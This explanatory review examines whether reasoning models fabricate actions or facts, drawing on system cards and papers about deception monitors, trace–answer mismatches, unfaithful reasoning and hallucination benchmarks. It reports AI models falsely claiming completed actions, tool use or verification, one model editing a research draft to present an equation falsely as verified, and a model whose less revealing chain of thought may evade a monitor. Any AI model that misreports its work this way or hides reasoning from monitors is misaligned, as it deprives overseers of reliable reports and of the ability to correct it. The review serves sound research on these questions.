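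On an internal set of conversations, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct (its precision) and that it caught 84% of the deceptive responses (its recall). Precision is lower when deception is rarer, so if deception was more common in the internal set than in ordinary traffic, a larger share of the flags on real conversations would be false alarms.

One kind of deception increased in gpt-5-thinking. It more often decided against citing sources when its instructions required them, although OpenAI noted that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite.

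The flag rates could also exclude some of the fabrications most relevant to this question. The monitor can detect an answer that contradicts its trace, but if a trace describes an imaginary Python run as real, an answer that reports the run would agree with it.

### Models released in 2026

Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI repeated these checks with a different method. It took conversations that represented recent traffic with GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and automatically labelled the new responses for deception. The labels covered the kinds of deception it had tracked for GPT-5 and two more it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. In one of those two, the model uses a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. This is almost the reverse of o3's behaviour, because the tool call is real but serves the wrong purpose.

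OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) presents this mainly as a way to catch a serious deterioration before release. OpenAI concluded that the new model was unlikely to bring very significant increases in misaligned behaviour, which is a weaker claim than saying that invented actions had become rarer. The method is also limited because the new model writes only the final response, so any false claims in the earlier turns come from its predecessor.

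OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), however, reports that in agentic coding (programming tasks where the model acts on its own) GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, although the absolute rates remained low. That category mostly covers real actions that nobody requested, such as deleting the wrong virtual machines. But in one case OpenAI found, the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, edited an internal research draft to falsely present an equation as computed and verified. This resembles o3's arithmetic, except that the false claim went into a document that other people might rely on.

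OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports two tests directly relevant to invented actions. In the first, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra coding tasks and checked their final responses for misleading statements, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made such statements four times as often as Astra.

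The second test gives the model a question that would normally require a web search but makes the search tool unavailable. The model fails if it doesn't disclose in its final message that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. This test covers more than invented searches, because a model can also fail by answering from memory without disclosing the problem.

These ratios show the direction of change but not how common the behaviour is. A fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10%, or 4% versus 1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty, and it ran both tests without a standard instruction its products use to discourage this kind of deception. The rates should therefore be lower in ordinary use than in the tests.

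The results also cannot be chained together to calculate how much more honest Astra is than o3. The GPT-5 coding test gave models tasks with an obstacle they could not overcome, while the Astra test used tasks OpenAI had selected because they tended to produce misleading reports. Even when OpenAI repeats a test under the same name, it notes that the figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. For instance, it reported a SimpleQA hallucination rate for o3 of 51% at launch and 46% in its later comparison with GPT-5.

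OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing mistakes. It found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the mistake the user had reported. Like PersonQA, this test doesn't measure whether the model claimed actions it hadn't taken.

The evidence from Astra's traces is harder to interpret. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and used an automated judge to check the model's chain of thought for signs of misaligned behaviour. Astra received about 53% fewer of the more serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information there, so some of the drop in flags could be due to less revealing traces. The coding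 and search tests are less affected by this problem because they check the final response for false or missing statements.

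## How often does the answer contradict the reasoning before it?

Transluce could not check whether o3's answers matched its hidden traces, but researchers can check this for models with public traces. If an answer contradicts its trace (a think–answer mismatch), the model can't simply have copied the trace's conclusion into the answer.

In May 2025, Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from three reasoning models, one for each training recipe, and had another reasoning model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, judge whether each answer contradicted its trace. The factual questions came from SimpleQA and from TriviaQA, an easier set of 17,944 questions. The models answered without access to documents.

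| Model | Recipe | Mismatches among wrong answers, SimpleQA | Mismatches among wrong answers, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distilled DeepSeek model | SFT-only | 1.0% | 1.7% |

DeepMath-Zero got about 66% of TriviaQA questions wrong, against 29% for GLM-4-Z1-32B, so the gap in mismatches is wider as a share of all questions. Wrong answers with a mismatch made up roughly 2.8% of DeepMath-Zero's responses and 0.3% of GLM-4-Z1-32B's.

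Even for DeepMath-Zero, the judge found no mismatch in more than 95% of the wrong answers. Some of those responses never reached an answer because the trace repeated itself until it ran out of space. Most of the others are at least compatible with propagation.

Yao and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, so they did not count cases where the trace ended on a wrong conclusion but the answer was right. Those cases matter for training because an outcome reward gives them full reward and so reinforces the mismatch. When the trace is right and the answer is wrong, the response gets no reward for accuracy, and training discourages it.

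*VIDEOP2R* (2025), a paper on training models to reason about video, warns that rewarding only the final answer can reinforce inconsistency between the reasoning and the answer. But in its example, the model reasons correctly about a statistics question and then gives the wrong answer, a mismatch that an accuracy reward would discourage.

### One model for each recipe

Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning without prior imitation training teaches a model the format of reasoning but does not train the link between the trace and the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning made their model's answers depend more on its traces. But Yao and colleagues studied only models released by other groups, so they could not test whether changing the training would change the mismatches between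 trace and answer.

Size is another possible explanation. DeepMath-Zero has about 7 billion parameters and GLM-4-Z1-32B has about 32 billion, and a smaller model may be worse at keeping its answers consistent with its reasoning. The distilled DeepSeek model could help separate size from training, but Yao and colleagues call it DPSK-Qwen-32B in their text and DPSK-Qwen-7B in their results table. If it was the 7B model, size is an unlikely cause, because a model the same size as DeepMath-Zero had far fewer mismatches. If it was the 32B model, size could still be the cause, because both low rates come from large models and the high rate comes from a small one. The 32B version is more likely, because the paper's list of tested models includes it and not the 7B version.

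Comparing GLM-4-Z1-32B with the distilled model is more useful for testing the carry-over hypothesis. GLM-4-Z1-32B went through reinforcement learning with checkable answers and the distilled model did not, yet they had the same mismatch rate on SimpleQA. This suggests that an outcome reward alone isn't enough to make a model contradict its trace, although one model trained each way is weak evidence.

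### How reliably can a judge spot a mismatch?

With rates this low, the judge's own errors matter a great deal. If Qwen3-32B wrongly flagged one consistent response in a hundred, the measured rate would be 1% even for a model that never contradicted itself. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that using a model as a judge may introduce bias. Their appendix includes the prompt for grading accuracy, but not the one for detecting mismatches.

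They also report that two non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, produced no mismatches. This is a weak check on the judge because these models don't write a separate trace with a conclusion that their answers could contradict.

People seem able to label contradictions between a trace and its answer consistently. In the survey by Yu and colleagues, two members of a laboratory each annotated 48 full traces without seeing the other's labels. They agreed on all 48, finding a contradiction in the same four. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 1.000. Kappa was lower for the same annotators' labels of unsupported premises (0.653) and invalid inferences (0.730), perhaps because it is easier to compare an answer with a stated conclusion than to decide whether a step is justified.

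That perfect score depends on only four positive cases. If one annotator had missed one of them, kappa would have fallen to about 0.85. The exercise measured agreement between two human annotators, not how common the problem is, so the four cases don't show that 8% of responses contradict their traces. It also doesn't show that Qwen3-32B would have agreed with the annotators.

*VIDEOP2R* tests an automated judge more directly. Annotators read the traces of 400 responses to multiple-choice questions and identified the answer each trace had reached. They agreed 95% of the time, and most disagreements arose where the reasoning was unclear and the model seemed to be guessing. Claude 3.7 did the same task with 96.5% accuracy.

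An error rate of 3.5% is higher than the mismatch rates Yao and colleagues found for two of their three models. Qwen3-32B may be more or less accurate than Claude 3.7, and misreading a trace doesn't always produce a false mismatch, but the 1% rates are too small to treat as precise. DeepMath-Zero's higher rate is harder to explain as judge error, although part of it could come from muddled traces that the judge misread.

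### Freddie Keppard and Fred Hager

Yao and colleagues illustrate mismatch with the distilled DeepSeek model's response to a question about which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. The trace includes the possibility that it was someone else, then concludes, with some doubt, that it was Freddie Keppard. The answer describes the band as a studio group associated with OKeh Records and names Fred Hager as its founder, without any sign of doubt.

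The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but this appears to be a mistake. Jelly Roll Morton led the Red Hot Peppers, who recorded for Victor. The answer still contradicts the trace, but the model named the wrong person in both.

This case is evidence against propagation because the answer can't have come from the trace's conclusion. It isn't conclusive, though, since Yao and colleagues print only the end of the trace. The model could have considered and rejected Hager earlier, in which case the answer would have come partly from the trace.

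The mismatch isn't evidence for carry-over either, because it may have a simpler explanation. A language model generates each word partly based on the words before it. This answer mentions OKeh Records before it names a founder, so the model may have produced a name it associated with that label. The fabrication would then have started in the answer, without any habit learned from traces.

A mismatch rate also doesn't measure how often models invent actions. A judge that compares conclusions could find no mismatch when the trace and answer both reach 408, even if only the answer mentions a Python run that never happened.

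### Answer thrashing

Wrong reference answers cause marking errors in tests, and in training they can teach a model to contradict its own reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a possible example, which the company calls "answer thrashing". During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers to a problem, and its wording became distressed. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5.

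In one transcript, Opus 4.6 worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48. It corrected itself several times, wrote that a demon had possessed it, and said it would answer 48 because its fingers were possessed. The transcript ends with a short derivation that reaches 24, followed by a boxed final answer of 48.

Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems where the reference answer used to assign the reward was wrong. Here the correct area was 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48. Suppose a model attempts this problem four times, works out 24 every time, and gives 48 as its final answer in two of the attempts. With 48 as the reference answer, DeepSeek's algorithm would give the two responses that answer 48 an advantage of +1 each and the two that answer 24 an advantage of −1 each, so training would directly reinforce the contradiction. Anthropic may use a different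 algorithm, but any reward based on that reference answer would favour 48.

The company's researchers also used an attribution graph, which traces an output back to the internal features that contributed to it. They traced the 48 to a feature they labelled "say 48", which was already active while the model processed the problem statement. An activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, described 48 as the standard answer to a classic geometry problem. Both results suggest that the model had memorized 48 and was inclined to write it before doing any reasoning.

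This is good evidence for Anthropic's explanation of this transcript, although Anthropic doesn't report retraining the model with the correct answer to see whether the thrashing stopped. If the explanation is right, the problem was that training rewarded the wrong answer, 48. Correcting the reference answer would have removed that reward, but penalizing false statements in the trace would not have.

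In April 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting that wrong reference answers are not always the cause. Mythos Preview also thrashed over variable names in code, among other things, trying to write one name but repeatedly producing another. Anthropic now suggests that the broader cause may be memorized sequences of text, of which memorized answers are only one kind.

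Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Neither figure measures how often the answer contradicted the reasoning. In most cases Mythos Preview recovered and gave the correct output in the text meant for the user, so the false statements stayed in the trace. Occasionally it gave up and returned something empty, such as a list with no items. Anthropic did not see this distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6 and does not expect it to be common in real use of either model.

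Opus 4.6 in the triangle transcript and o3 in its arithmetic both blamed a typing error, although neither had typed anything. Opus 4.6 had at least made a real slip, writing a different number from the one it had worked out, but its explanation was still false. If Anthropic is right, the cause was a memorized answer, which the model did not mention in the parts of the transcript that Anthropic published.

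The same transcript shows why mismatch can be hard to label. The final answer of 48 contradicts the calculation in the trace but matches the model's statement that it would answer 48. Two careful judges could disagree about whether this is a mismatch, depending on whether they treat the calculation or the statement as the conclusion.

### When the trace and the answer agree

A model can also give an answer that agrees with its trace but doesn't depend on it. For example, a model might remember that 17 × 24 is 408, write out a multiplication that reaches 408, and give that as its answer. The response is consistent, but the multiplication did not produce the answer. Researchers call such a trace unfaithful. Yu and colleagues treat faithfulness and visible consistency as separate questions because an annotator who reads only the response can check its consistency but not its faithfulness.

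In the triangle problem, the memorized answer was wrong and the calculation was right, so the conflict was visible. If the model had made an arithmetic mistake that led to 48, the trace would have matched the answer, and a judge looking for mismatches would have found none. A low mismatch rate therefore doesn't show that a model's answers come from its traces.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that this hidden kind of unfaithfulness is more typical than open contradiction. The researchers compared the written reasoning steps with an internal signal of the answer the model was heading towards, and analysed about 168,000 steps where the two did not match. In 58% of them, the model had apparently already settled on an answer and was still writing plausible-looking steps towards it. The share ranged from 37.4% for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to 75.4% for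 Qwen-3.5-9B.

These percentages are much higher than the mismatch rates of Yao and colleagues, but the two can't be compared directly. Yao and colleagues counted whole responses with wrong answers, while the 2026 study counted individual steps that it had already identified as mismatched. The 2026 study also depends on its internal signal being a good guide to what the model has decided. In support of this, the researchers found that replacing the text of these steps hardly changed the accuracy of the final answers, while replacing other steps reduced it more.

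A model can also mention something in its trace but leave it out of its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studied open-weight reasoning models given prompts that contained a hint about the answer. In 55.4% of cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its trace but not in its answer. The reverse happened in only 0.5% of cases. Some answers may have been cut off before the model could mention the hint, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most about 3 percentage points. Omissions were about as common after short traces as after long ones, so losing track of a long argument doesn't seem to be the cause.

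Leaving out a hint doesn't contradict the trace and isn't in itself a fabrication. But if the answer also includes a claim that the model worked everything out independently, that claim is false, and the trace is evidence against it. Propagation can't explain the false claim if the trace accurately describes how the hint was used. The incentive that Halstead and Westover describe could explain it, because a grader that sees only the answer may rate a response higher if it appears properly worked out.

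## Do repeated flawed steps make the answer wrong?

A faulty trace can lead to a wrong answer without contradicting it. Yao and colleagues looked for one such fault, flaw repetition, in which a trace repeats the same flawed line of thought in different words. They used the same wrong answers and judge as for mismatches. The last two columns of the table give the share of wrong answers with neither fault. These are minimum values, because the judge could find both faults in one response.

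| Model | Recipe | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Neither fault, SimpleQA | Neither fault, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | 5.6% | 5.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| Distilled DeepSeek model | SFT-only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 89.3% | 80.4% |

For every model and test, at least 77% of the wrong answers showed neither fault. In most cases the model presumably just had the fact wrong in both the trace and the answer.

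The two faults also can't fully explain why DeepMath-Zero scored 20.1 percentage points below its base model on TriviaQA. Wrong answers with either fault made up at most 12.5% of its responses. Even if all of them would otherwise have been right, more than 7 points of the drop would remain unexplained.

The rates also don't rise and fall with the use of outcome rewards. GLM-4-Z1-32B was trained on such rewards and had the lowest rates. The distilled model learned only by imitation, yet it had a higher rate on TriviaQA than DeepMath-Zero. These results don't support the idea that rewarding only the answer makes a trace loop.

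### Traces that never reach an answer

In the paper's example of flaw repetition, DeepMath-Zero was asked what Daemon Targaryen, a character in the television series *House of the Dragon*, says to Rhaenyra about living in fear. Its trace gives a line about life being a game of fear, then keeps repeating it with small changes. The paper records the result as no valid answer because of endless repetition.

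The quotation may well be invented, but the response ends before giving an answer, so the invention can't have carried over into one. Yao and colleagues define flaw repetition partly as failing to stop thinking before the model runs out of space, and their published rates don't separate these unfinished responses from ones that reached a wrong answer.

If a trace repeats itself until it runs out of space, the response is wrong by definition because it has no answer. For the other traces, the rates can't show whether repetition is linked to errors, because the judge saw only wrong answers. If DeepMath-Zero also repeated itself in 15% of its correct TriviaQA responses, repetition would be equally common in right and wrong answers and wouldn't help explain the errors.

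Yu and colleagues add that an error counts as propagated only when someone has confirmed it and a later claim depends on it. Repetition alone isn't enough, because a model may mention an error several times and then discard it. The survey's two annotators judged whether later claims depended on an error fairly consistently, with a kappa of 0.858.

### Hard questions can produce both

Even with a comparison group, flawed traces could be correlated with wrong answers without causing them, because hard questions tend to produce more mistakes in both.

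Suppose a model correctly answers 20% of 100 hard questions and 90% of 100 easy ones. Half of its traces on the hard questions contain a flaw, compared with 10% on the easy ones. Suppose also that flaws have no effect, so that within each group the model is right equally often with and without one.

| | Flawed traces | Correct after a flawed trace | Unflawed traces | Correct after an unflawed trace |
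|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions | 50 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Easy questions | 10 | 9 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 60 | 19 (32%) | 140 | 91 (65%) |

Flawed traces lead to a correct answer 32% of the time and unflawed ones 65% of the time, but the flaws had no effect on the answers. The whole 33-point gap arises because the two groups contain different mixes of questions. To find out whether flaws cause wrong answers, researchers have to compare traces written for the same question, or change the flaw and see whether the answer changes.

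### Wrong facts in the trace

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, made the comparison within questions. They mainly studied why reasoning would help a model answer simple factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book, which have no steps to work through. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, without access to search.

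Reasoning helped every model on both sets. The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how many questions the model got right at least once. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled that number.

Part of the benefit of reasoning did not depend on the trace's content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On a single attempt at SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 20.6% with reasoning off, 26.2% with the repeated text and 27.9% with normal traces, though the last figure comes from a slightly smaller set of questions. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 45.7%, 55.4% and 56.9%. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came with a trace that contained no facts, true or false. Over many attempts, the repeated text did clearly worse than real traces, so the content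 mattered more there.

To test the content, the researchers extracted the facts from each trace and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then gave the remaining facts to the model with its reasoning off. This helped more than filler text of similar length. In one case, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded when given the facts from its own trace, which included the first nine kings but not the tenth.

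If true statements help a model remember, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong. They left out traces that had no facts or whose check was inconclusive.

| | Correct answers after clean traces | Correct answers after hallucinated traces |
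|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps are calculated across all the questions together, so differences in question difficulty could produce them, as in the invented example. The checker may add to the problem, because it was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence either way. That would count some obscure truths as hallucinations, and such truths are probably more common in traces about obscure subjects. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and found all of them right, but 20 is a small sample.

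They then compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, using only questions with at least 10 of each. They plotted each question's success rate after hallucinated traces against its success rate after clean ones and fitted a line. The slope would be 1 if the two rates were always equal, but it was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a model that answers a question correctly 50% of the time after clean traces would answer it correctly about 42% or 43% of the time after hallucinated ones. That drop is far smaller than the pooled one on EntityQuestions, where the success rate fell by more than half, so most of the pooled drop probably came from question difficulty.

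Even the smaller effect may be partly due to random error. With only 10 clean traces for a question and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. Random error on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line, so the slope would fall somewhat below 1 even if wrong facts did no harm.

Another of the paper's results avoids this problem. The researchers calculated how accurate the model would be if it answered only from certain traces. They averaged within each question first so that every row covers the same questions.

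| Traces used | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only traces that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only traces whose stated facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Excluding the traces with wrong facts raised accuracy by 1.1 points on one set and 1.4 on the other. The difference between clean and hallucinated traces must be larger, because the middle row includes many clean traces. The association remains when difficulty is held constant, though it still looks modest.

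It is unclear whether the wrong facts caused the wrong answers. Two traces for the same question differ only in their text, so something in the text must explain any real difference in how often the model is right. The cause could be the false statement or something that tends to accompany it, such as a string of bad candidate answers. Yu and colleagues raise this objection, arguing that because the researchers observed the facts and did not insert them, the model's confidence or another property of the trace may explain the gap.

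A false statement might sometimes help a model recall a fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) argues that the right reasoning for recall is whatever brings out the memory, even if it isn't deductive or doesn't make sense to a person. For example, a wrong date attached to the right person could in principle still lead a model to the right book.

### What late steps attend to

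Evidence of how an early error reaches a later step would make a correlation more convincing. In *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence inside two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

A language model passes each word through a stack of layers, and a researcher can read off a provisional prediction for the next word at any of them. Sun and colleagues' reasoning score measures how far the predictions at selected late layers differ from the final one. For a step $c_k$ in the trace,

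$$R_k = \frac{1}{|c_k|}\sum_{t \in c_k}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}\big(q_N(t),\, q_j(t)\big)$$

where $t$ runs over the tokens in the step, $\mathcal{J}$ is the set of late layers, $q_j$ is the prediction at layer $j$ and $q_N$ is the prediction at the last layer. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and it is zero when they are identical. If a late layer already favours 408 as strongly as the last layer does, it adds almost nothing to the score. If it still favours 398, it adds more.

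Sun and colleagues interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a very high one as overthinking. As a check, they added irrelevant remarks to school maths problems and found that steps misled by the remarks scored lower than other steps. But a low score doesn't prove an error, since some steps may score low because they are easy.

To study how errors spread, they identified the five earlier steps to which the model paid most attention at each step in the last quarter of a trace. Their attention score is the share of those five with an unusually low or high reasoning score, averaged over the late steps. It was significantly higher in hallucinated traces than in truthful ones in all three areas they tested: maths, science and questions that combine several facts. They describe this as the model attending to earlier hallucinated steps, although nobody had checked whether the steps with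 outlying scores were false.

The paper charts the difference and marks its statistical significance, but significance doesn't measure size. The performance of the paper's hallucination detector gives a better idea of how large the difference is. The detector combines the attention score with three other signals, but for the 7B model on the questions that combine facts, the best weights for judging single traces were zero for the other three. With the attention score alone, a hallucinated trace scored higher than a truthful one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Each question contributed one trace of each kind, so question difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

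When the researchers had the detector rank several traces for one question, removing the attention score cut its success on those same questions from 76.6% to 63.8% for the 7B model. For the 14B model, the drop was less than one point. In maths and science, the 7B detector did equally well without the score.

Sun and colleagues' dataset can't show how often a flawed step makes the answer wrong, because they selected traces in which the model rarely recovered. They labelled a trace as hallucinated only if, from some step onwards, at least 15 of 16 fresh continuations (more than 90%) failed. Continuations from a given step share all the text before it, so this is good evidence that the model rarely recovered from those points. But a trace with a mistake that the model usually corrects would not meet the condition.

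Sun and colleagues blame outcome rewards for both shallow and overthought steps. But the models they examined learned by imitation, so this explanation could apply only indirectly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with an added reward for a moderately high reasoning score. On 500 maths problems, one model reached 78.8% accuracy, compared with 77.0% under standard training, and the other reached 49.0%, compared with 48.0%. These gains are small, and the researchers did not measure whether the models made fewer false statements.

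### Questions with nothing to recall

Reasoning helps far less when the model never learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Thinking to Recall*, distinguishes facts a model has stored but can't recall directly from facts it hasn't stored. In models built to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts but only 5–15% of the others.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested the extreme case by asking models about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names into more than 60,000 plausible new ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that appeared in a collection of more than 2 trillion tokens of text. A model that explains such a term is fabricating by definition. Their hallucination rate is the share of responses in which Gemini 2.5 Flash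 judged that the model did not abstain.

The table shows some of Jung and Gonen's results for invented terms. They class the last two models in the table as non-reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 32B is a distilled model, and GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
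| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones. This holds for most of the models they compared, but the non-reasoning Gemma 3 12B hallucinated at a higher rate than either reasoning model on every type of question. The models also come from different developers with different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

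GPT-OSS-20B's answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. At low effort, it almost always avoided confirming that an invented term was real when asked whether the term existed. But when asked what such a term meant, a question that assumes the term exists, it gave an explanation more than half the time.

In GPT-OSS-20B, raising reasoning effort from low to medium lowered the fabrication rate on all four types of question Jung and Gonen compared, both for invented terms and for invented names of events, places and works. This counts against the simple view that a model that reasons longer invents more and repeats it in its answer, though the comparison covers only one model at two settings. Yu and colleagues note that a longer trace gives a model more chances to correct errors as well as to make them.

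Some of the drop may also come from responses that Jung and Gonen left out. They counted only responses with a final answer, and at medium and high effort GPT-OSS-20B often wrote such long traces that it hit the token limit before giving one. If it would have gone on to describe the invented term in most of those cases, the measured rate would fall without any improvement in the model. Yao and colleagues counted an unfinished response as wrong in their example, so the same endless loop can raise the error rate in their study and lower it in Jung and Gonen's.

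## Do models trained on outcome rewards state more falsehoods?

If outcome rewards teach models to fabricate, models trained on them should give more false answers than their non-reasoning counterparts. Yao and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and compared each with a non-reasoning counterpart. The table shows the percentage of questions each model in a pair answered correctly, with the non-reasoning model's figure first.

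| Recipe | Counterpart | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT+RL | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| SFT+RL | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| SFT+RL | GLM-4-32B-Base | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| RL-only | MiMo-7B-Base | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
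| RL-only | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| RL-only | Qwen2.5-32B | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| SFT-only | Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled DeepSeek 14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| SFT-only | Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled DeepSeek 32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| SFT-only | Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled DeepSeek 8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| SFT-only | Llama-3.3-70B | Distilled DeepSeek 70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
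| SFT-only | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four SFT+RL models did better on both tests. All three RL-only models did worse on TriviaQA, and two of them also did worse on SimpleQA. The five SFT-only models had mixed results on the individual tests, but each model's average score across the two fell, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate than its counterpart even though it was trained on outcome rewards, and the SFT-only models lost accuracy after a training stage that didn't use them. These results are evidence against the claim that outcome rewards alone cause fabrication.

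The SFT+RL results are weaker evidence than they look, though, because only GLM-4-Z1-32B is compared with its own starting model. Two of the other comparison models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4-9B, had already had further training of their own. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses a single model with reasoning switched off and then on. Any effect of reinforcement learning on its weights affects both scores, so the difference measures only the benefit of reasoning before answering.

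The RL-only comparisons do use the models that the developers started from, and they show the largest losses. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, for example, lost 29.9 points on TriviaQA. Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning is unstable unless the model is first trained by imitation. But some of the lost accuracy may come from responses that never reached an answer, and their paper doesn't report how many of these MiMo-7B-RL-Zero produced.

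Training might also have overwritten facts stored in the model. To examine this, Yao and colleagues measured the average change in each model's parameters during training. The change was nearly 300 times as large in GLM-4-Z1-32B as in DeepMath-Zero, yet GLM-4-Z1-32B gained accuracy on TriviaQA and DeepMath-Zero lost 20.1 points. Large parameter changes therefore don't explain the losses, although a small change to certain parameters could still reduce accuracy.

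### What the distilled models learned from R1

The distilled DeepSeek models complicate the argument because they learned from text written by R1, which was itself trained on outcome rewards. If R1's traces contained invented facts, the distilled models learned to imitate those too, so outcome rewards could have harmed them indirectly. But this explanation must account for why R1 was more accurate than V3 on both tests while the distilled models mostly lost accuracy.

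A difference in knowledge between R1 and a smaller model trained on its traces could account for it. Suppose R1 correctly states an obscure date that it has stored. A smaller model that imitates the sentence may learn to give precise dates without having stored them. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge can increase hallucinations. If so, the smaller model could learn to fabricate without an outcome reward, even if every statement in R1's traces were true.

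The losses of the distilled DeepSeek models are roughly consistent with this. The 8B model lost 9.6 points on average, while the 14B, 32B and 70B models lost between 1.7 and 2.8. But the 8B and 70B models are based on Llama and the other two on Qwen, so size isn't the only difference.

### Accuracy can rise along with falsehoods

The accuracy figures also don't show how many false answers the models gave. A model that declines fewer questions can give both more correct answers and more false ones, as o3 did on PersonQA compared with o1.

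Yao and colleagues' grading instructions had a separate category for unattempted questions, but their tables give only the percentage correct. The SFT+RL models could therefore have become more accurate while also stating more falsehoods, and a model that lost accuracy may have stated fewer if it declined more questions.

### Does confidence match accuracy?

Yao and colleagues also studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, took the most common answer and used its share of the ten responses as the model's confidence. If a model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, its confidence is 0.8, and if the model is well calibrated, about 80% of such answers are correct.

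The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the mismatch. It groups the questions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

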